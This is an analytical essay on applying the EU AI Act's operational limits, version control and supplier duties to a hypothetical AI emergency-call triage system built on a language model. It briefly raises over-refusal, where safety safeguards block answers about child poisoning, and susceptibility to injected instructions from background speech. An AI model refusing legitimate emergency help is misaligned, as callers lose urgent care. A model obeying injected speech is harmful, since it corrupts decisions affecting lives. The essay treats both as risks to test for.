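A literal reading of the Act might treat narrower conditions as a modified purpose and require a new assessment. That would delay a change that protects callers, and the Blue Guide's question about increased risk suggests that no new assessment is needed. The provider can probably make the change as a corrective action, provided that the control centre has enough staff for the extra calls. Otherwise, the new limit creates a hazard. Under Article 9(5), the provider must also examine whether retraining on calls from the new exchange would solve the problem.

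### How often should a provider update?

CERRE argues that frequent updating is intrinsic to AI and that a broad concept of substantial modification would discourage providers from improving their systems. Companies that benefit from lighter rules, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported the series in which the paper appeared, although CERRE states that its research is independent. The argument still has merit, because if every correction led to a full reassessment, a provider might leave a known fault in place until the next major release.

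CERRE acknowledges the opposing concern that many small updates could undermine the rules. Eight updates that each lower sensitivity by half a percentage point would reduce it from 96% to 92%. The provider would probably not notice any single drop, since detecting a fall of even one point takes about 2,560 labelled emergencies. It should therefore compare every new version with both the version it originally assessed and the previous version.

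Testing also limits how often a provider can responsibly update. At 5 labelled emergencies a day, a single centre collects about 455 in three months, none of which may also be used for training. To support a claim of at least 94% sensitivity, the new version would have to catch 438 of them, or 96.3%. A version with a true sensitivity of 96% would fail that test more often than not. Quarterly retraining is therefore realistic for a provider that collects calls from many centres, but not for one with a single customer. However, leaving a serious fault in place may be riskier than releasing an urgent correction after a smaller test. In that case, the provider should state the size of the test and monitor the new version more closely.

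### Version records and returning to the previous version

Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications. For the call system, a useful version record would contain the model's parameters, the software, the threshold, the detector settings, and the training data or a precise description of them. It would also link to the test report and the instructions in force at the time, and state the reason for the change, who approved it, and when each centre started and stopped using the version.

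The ten-year retention duty in Article 18 doesn't expressly cover superseded editions of the technical documentation, but the provider should keep them anyway. If a family asks about an old call, the current documentation may describe a different model from the one that scored it. The log shows which version scored the call, and the record for that version shows what the provider knew at the time about its limits.

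Good records also let the provider return to the previous version when an update goes wrong. The provider has to restore the old threshold, detector settings and instructions along with the model, because the old model with the new threshold would be an untested system. If the update added a language, calls in that language must go back to call-takers.

The Act has no special rule for restoring an earlier version of a system. If the provider has already assessed that version, restoring it should not normally need a new assessment, especially if the change plan provides for it. However, the earlier version may still have the fault that led the provider to replace it. If the provider retrained the model because a new telephone exchange had reduced sensitivity to 92%, the old version's sensitivity will still be 92%, and the control centre may be better off suspending the system until the provider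 has a version that works.

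## Can operational limits be set for systems built on general-purpose models?

So far, the provider of the emergency-call system has owned its model and decided when to change it. Many providers instead rent a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, from a supplier and build it into their products. Large language models, which take in and produce text, are the best-known general-purpose models.

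Suppose the provider rebuilds the call system to turn each call into text with speech recognition software and send the text to the supplier's servers with an instruction to answer "life-threatening" or "other". On the 1,000 recorded emergencies, the rebuilt system again catches 960.

A sceptic could argue that nobody can state operational limits for such a system:

1. An operational limit requires a tested range.
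2. A language model accepts almost any text, so no test can cover its range.
3. Suppliers often don't disclose their training data.
4. The provider therefore can't tell which inputs are unfamiliar to the model, or where its performance stops being reliable.

### Where the argument fails

The first premise is true, but a tested range depends on the provider's tests, not on the model's training. The 1,000 recordings are evidence of how the system performs on emergency calls, whether the model learned from medical textbooks or film scripts.

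The second premise is true of the model but only partly true of the system. The provider can restrict the task to sorting calls in one language, and software can reject any answer other than the two marks. But callers can still say anything, and the model might mistake words from a television for an instruction. The provider therefore needs a random sample of real calls. If a kind of failure never occurs in 1,000 sampled calls, the provider can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 0.3% of calls, or 3 a day. After 30,000 calls without one, the bound falls to one every ten days. The provider doesn't need to list everything callers might say, but the bound holds only while future calls resemble the sample.

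The third premise is often true. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about two models that Anthropic released in June 2026, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scored Google 0 for disclosing which data from its own products it uses in training. Google Cloud warns customers about "edge cases", meaning rare situations that the training data represent poorly, but customers who can't see the data can't tell which situations those are.

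Secrecy about the training data causes two problems. The provider can't check whether the model has already seen the test material, which would inflate the results. Such exposure is unlikely for confidential recordings but quite likely for published exam questions. The provider also can't measure how much a call differs from the training examples, so it loses one way of detecting unfamiliar calls. Disclosure would not reveal every weakness, however, since models also fail on familiar inputs.

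The conclusion that operational limits can't be set doesn't follow for a system with one narrow task. It is much more convincing for an assistant sold for any kind of office work, because each new customer changes the mix of uses, so no sample of them stays representative. The provider of such an assistant can state limits only for the tasks it has tested separately.

### Limits on what the system may do

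A provider can also define a limit by the consequences of an error. In the rebuilt call system, the model can only return a mark, so it can't cancel an ambulance or end a call. This kind of limit holds even when no one recognises that an input is unfamiliar.

Operational limits matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases and other software. An agent handling emergency calls might look up the caller's address, choose an ambulance and send it. If such a task took 20 steps and each independently succeeded 99% of the time, the agent would complete only about 82% of tasks without an error. The provider could let the agent suggest an ambulance but require a dispatcher to confirm the choice. The provider should also fix the list of tools the agent can use. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value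 Chain*, points out that an agent may not connect to an outside web service until it is running, so the service's operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

Restricting actions limits the harm from each error, but the provider still has to measure and declare how often errors occur. A dispatcher who confirms hundreds of suggestions a day may also stop reading them.

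### Long tasks and real users

Tests of long tasks show why an average success rate is a poor basis for a limit. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. In November 2025, they were nearly five hours and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Later models can complete much longer tasks, but between these two models the task length at 50% success grew about fivefold, while the length at 80% less than doubled. A provider that needs a 94% success rate therefore has to test its system at that rate.

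Models can also perform worse when they receive information over several turns of a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on the same tasks, given either in one complete instruction or bit by bit. Performance was on average 39% lower with the bit-by-bit version, partly because models settled on an answer too early. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss. Emergency callers also reveal facts gradually, so the call system should send the model the whole transcript in a fresh request whenever the caller adds something.

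Good test results may not carry over to real users either. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, up to calling an ambulance. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group without them. Some participants left out important details, a problem that a test on complete written cases can't detect. The models were already old when the study appeared, and newer ones may ask better questions. For the call system, the 1,000 recordings are better evidence than any medical exam score, though they don't show how call-takers react to the marks.

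### What the supplier owes the provider

The company that builds the call system is its provider and must manage the risk of the whole system, including the rented model. The AI Act gives the company two main ways to get information from the model's supplier.

Suppliers of general-purpose models must document them for the companies that build on them. AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, maximum input size, and the type and provenance of its training data. The list does not include error rates or known weaknesses. Suppliers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also answer requests from these companies for information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, normally within 14 days, according to the *Transparency Chapter* reproduced by the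 Future of Life Institute. Suppliers may still protect trade secrets.

The other way is a contract. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies listed in this rule. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open-source general-purpose models are not.

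Schnurr suggests that suppliers could share average performance, how it varies between contexts, what may trigger a decline, and notice of updates. Schnurr also notes that a provider typically cannot access the supplier's logs. The call system should therefore keep its own record of the text it sent, the answer it received and the model version named in the reply.

A provider that rents the model through a cloud company may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr proposes that each company in the chain should then ask its own supplier for information, and that the duty under Article 25(4) should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is more practical than asking the provider to find and sign agreements with every company upstream. But Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely doesn't address exchanges further up the chain, so a question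 about the model could go unanswered because the cloud company never secured a right to the answer. The provider should settle how it will get such answers before choosing a supplier.

#### When a supplier excludes high-risk uses

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, suppliers of finished general-purpose systems, such as chat assistants, can't avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in a disclaimer if their marketing promotes those uses. Under the draft, high-risk uses are also part of the intended purpose if the supplier's material presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses.

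DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls it a "very significant expansion" of the rules' scope. A supplier whose assistant falls under this rule would need test evidence for each high-risk use it hadn't excluded, such as sorting CVs or emergency calls. It would have to either test those uses or stop advertising them, which seems a fair choice.

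However, the draft's reasoning is weak where it applies the rule particularly to "reasonably foreseeable" uses, because the Act uses that phrase for misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. The draft's main test, how the supplier presents the product, fits the Act's definition of intended purpose much better. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities under Article 25.

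### Who supervises such systems?

The July 2026 amendment widened the role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 75*, the Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. The exceptions are several fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, where national authorities supervise these systems. The Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

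Emergency calls are not among these exceptions. If the model's supplier also sold the call system, the AI Office would supervise the system and receive its reports of serious incidents. In the example, an independent company built the system, so a national authority does both. According to the European Union's recitals, deployers outside the provider's group remain under national supervision, so a national authority would supervise the control centre in either case.

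If a national authority can't complete an investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant. If a change to the model had lowered sensitivity from 96% to 92%, the system would miss about 60 more emergencies in that time. The provider's contract should therefore give it faster access to information about the model.

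### What the Code of Practice asks of the largest developers

The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and covers systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm, for example through help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Article 9 imposes a different duty, which covers the risks of one high-risk system, including harm to a single caller. The commitments below come from *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

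| | Call system under Article 9 | Model under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible company | Provider of the call system | Supplier of the model |
| Main record | Risk management file | Model Report, sent to the AI Office by the time of release |
| Conditions | Limits beyond which the provider doesn't vouch for performance | Foreseeable conditions under which the reasons for accepting the systemic risk would no longer hold |
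| Reasons to update | Regular review, monitoring results, changes to the system | Changed capabilities, tools or uses; serious incidents or near misses; doubts about the tests |
| Monitoring | Reviewed sample of calls | Methods such as user feedback and incident reports, plus free access for outside evaluators |

Suppliers must also update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. If a supplier deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before making the change available.

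The required statement of conditions is the closest thing in the Code to an operational limit, but the provider of the call system may never see it. The full report goes to the AI Office, and suppliers must publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Even the full report might not help, because a new version of the model could pose no more biological risk and still miss more heart attacks. Under the European Union's recitals, codes of practice grant no presumption of conformity, so a supplier's signature can't replace the provider's own tests.

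### How one laboratory states its model's limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards set a limit defined by task and consequence. A customer can learn from this limit what kind of work the product may refuse, but not how many emergencies it would miss on a noisy phone line.

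The refusals could also affect the call system. If a parent reports that a child has drunk pesticide, a safeguard against misuse of biology or chemistry might block the answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic cautioned that the safeguards in the earlier Fable 5 could inappropriately hinder performance. The provider has to test whether the system's safeguards block answers to calls about poisoning.

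In July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. For known limitations, the card refers readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. A robot maker then has to judge which of that model's limitations matter for a machine that moves. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) warns that model cards may change, so a provider should save the edition of the card that describes the model version it tested.

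### When the supplier changes the model

A new version of a model can improve overall but get worse in one respect, and a provider that tracks only the share of correct answers can miss the decline. OpenAI's system card of April 2025 compared its models o1 and o3 on questions about people. The newer o3 answered 59% correctly, up from 47% for o1, but its rate of false claims rose from 16% to 33%.

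Performance can also change when the supplier keeps the same version. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had made its models' answers worse during August and early September. One fault sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting.

Documents and safeguards can change within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated 9 June, and its changelog lists corrections made two days later. One corrects the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on a business simulation from "max" to "high". The changelog also refers to the "initial version" of a safeguard, which suggests that Anthropic had already changed it. A provider that sets the effort level for its own system should treat that setting as part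 of the tested configuration.

The model may even become unavailable. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the card, access to both models was suspended on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US export-control directive. A control centre that depended on either model would have needed a procedure for working without it.

### Two entries for the register of limits

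The provider's contract should fix the model version, require notice of updates and state how long the old version will remain available. A separate check is also needed because faults can occur without notice. In an invented example, a rebuilt system caught 960 of 1,000 emergencies in testing, marked 34 as "other" and returned no valid mark for the remaining 6, all calls about poisoning.

| Field | No valid mark | Unannounced model update |
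|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model refuses or returns anything except the two permitted marks | The model's behaviour differs from that of the tested version |
| Tested range | Calls that received a valid mark | One named version, with fixed instructions and settings |
| Evidence | Test report: 994 of 1,000 emergencies received a valid mark | Test report and saved marks for the 1,000 recordings |
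| Expected performance inside | 960 of 994 caught, or 96.6% | 96% sensitivity |
| Expected behaviour outside | No usable mark; about one emergency every three days | Unknown; ordinary-looking marks may be wrong |
| Means of detection | Software checks every answer | System sorts the 1,000 recordings again every night; alarm if 14 or more marks differ |
| Required action | Screen shows "not assessed"; call-taker sets the priority | Provider restores the tested version. If it can't, the centre works without marks when the new version catches fewer than 955; otherwise the provider tests it on new calls within a week |
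| Responsible person | Shift supervisor at the centre | Provider's head of engineering |
| Review date | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028, and at every announced update |
| Linked hazard | Life-threatening call scored too low | Life-threatening call scored too low |

The threshold of 14 leaves room for a language model to answer the same question differently on different nights. If about 5 of the 1,000 marks usually differ from the saved ones when nothing has changed, chance alone would trigger an alarm only about once every four years. The two versions in the earlier retraining example disagreed on 46 recordings, although the total number of catches barely changed, so a similar update would trigger an alarm on the first night. A fall in sensitivity to 92% on these recordings would change at least 40 marks and also trigger an alarm on the first night, while the running score would take about 40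 days to detect it.

The recordings contain health data, so the provider needs a legal basis for sending them and a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping them or training on them. If the supplier trained a model on them, the nightly results would also be misleadingly good.

The nightly check can miss faults that affect only some requests. If a tenth of the calls sent to a faulty server got a different mark, a fault affecting 16% of requests would change about 16 marks and almost certainly trigger the alarm. A fault affecting 0.8% would change about one, which the provider couldn't distinguish from ordinary variation. The check also can't detect a change in the callers, because the recordings stay the same, so the provider still has to review a random sample of live calls.
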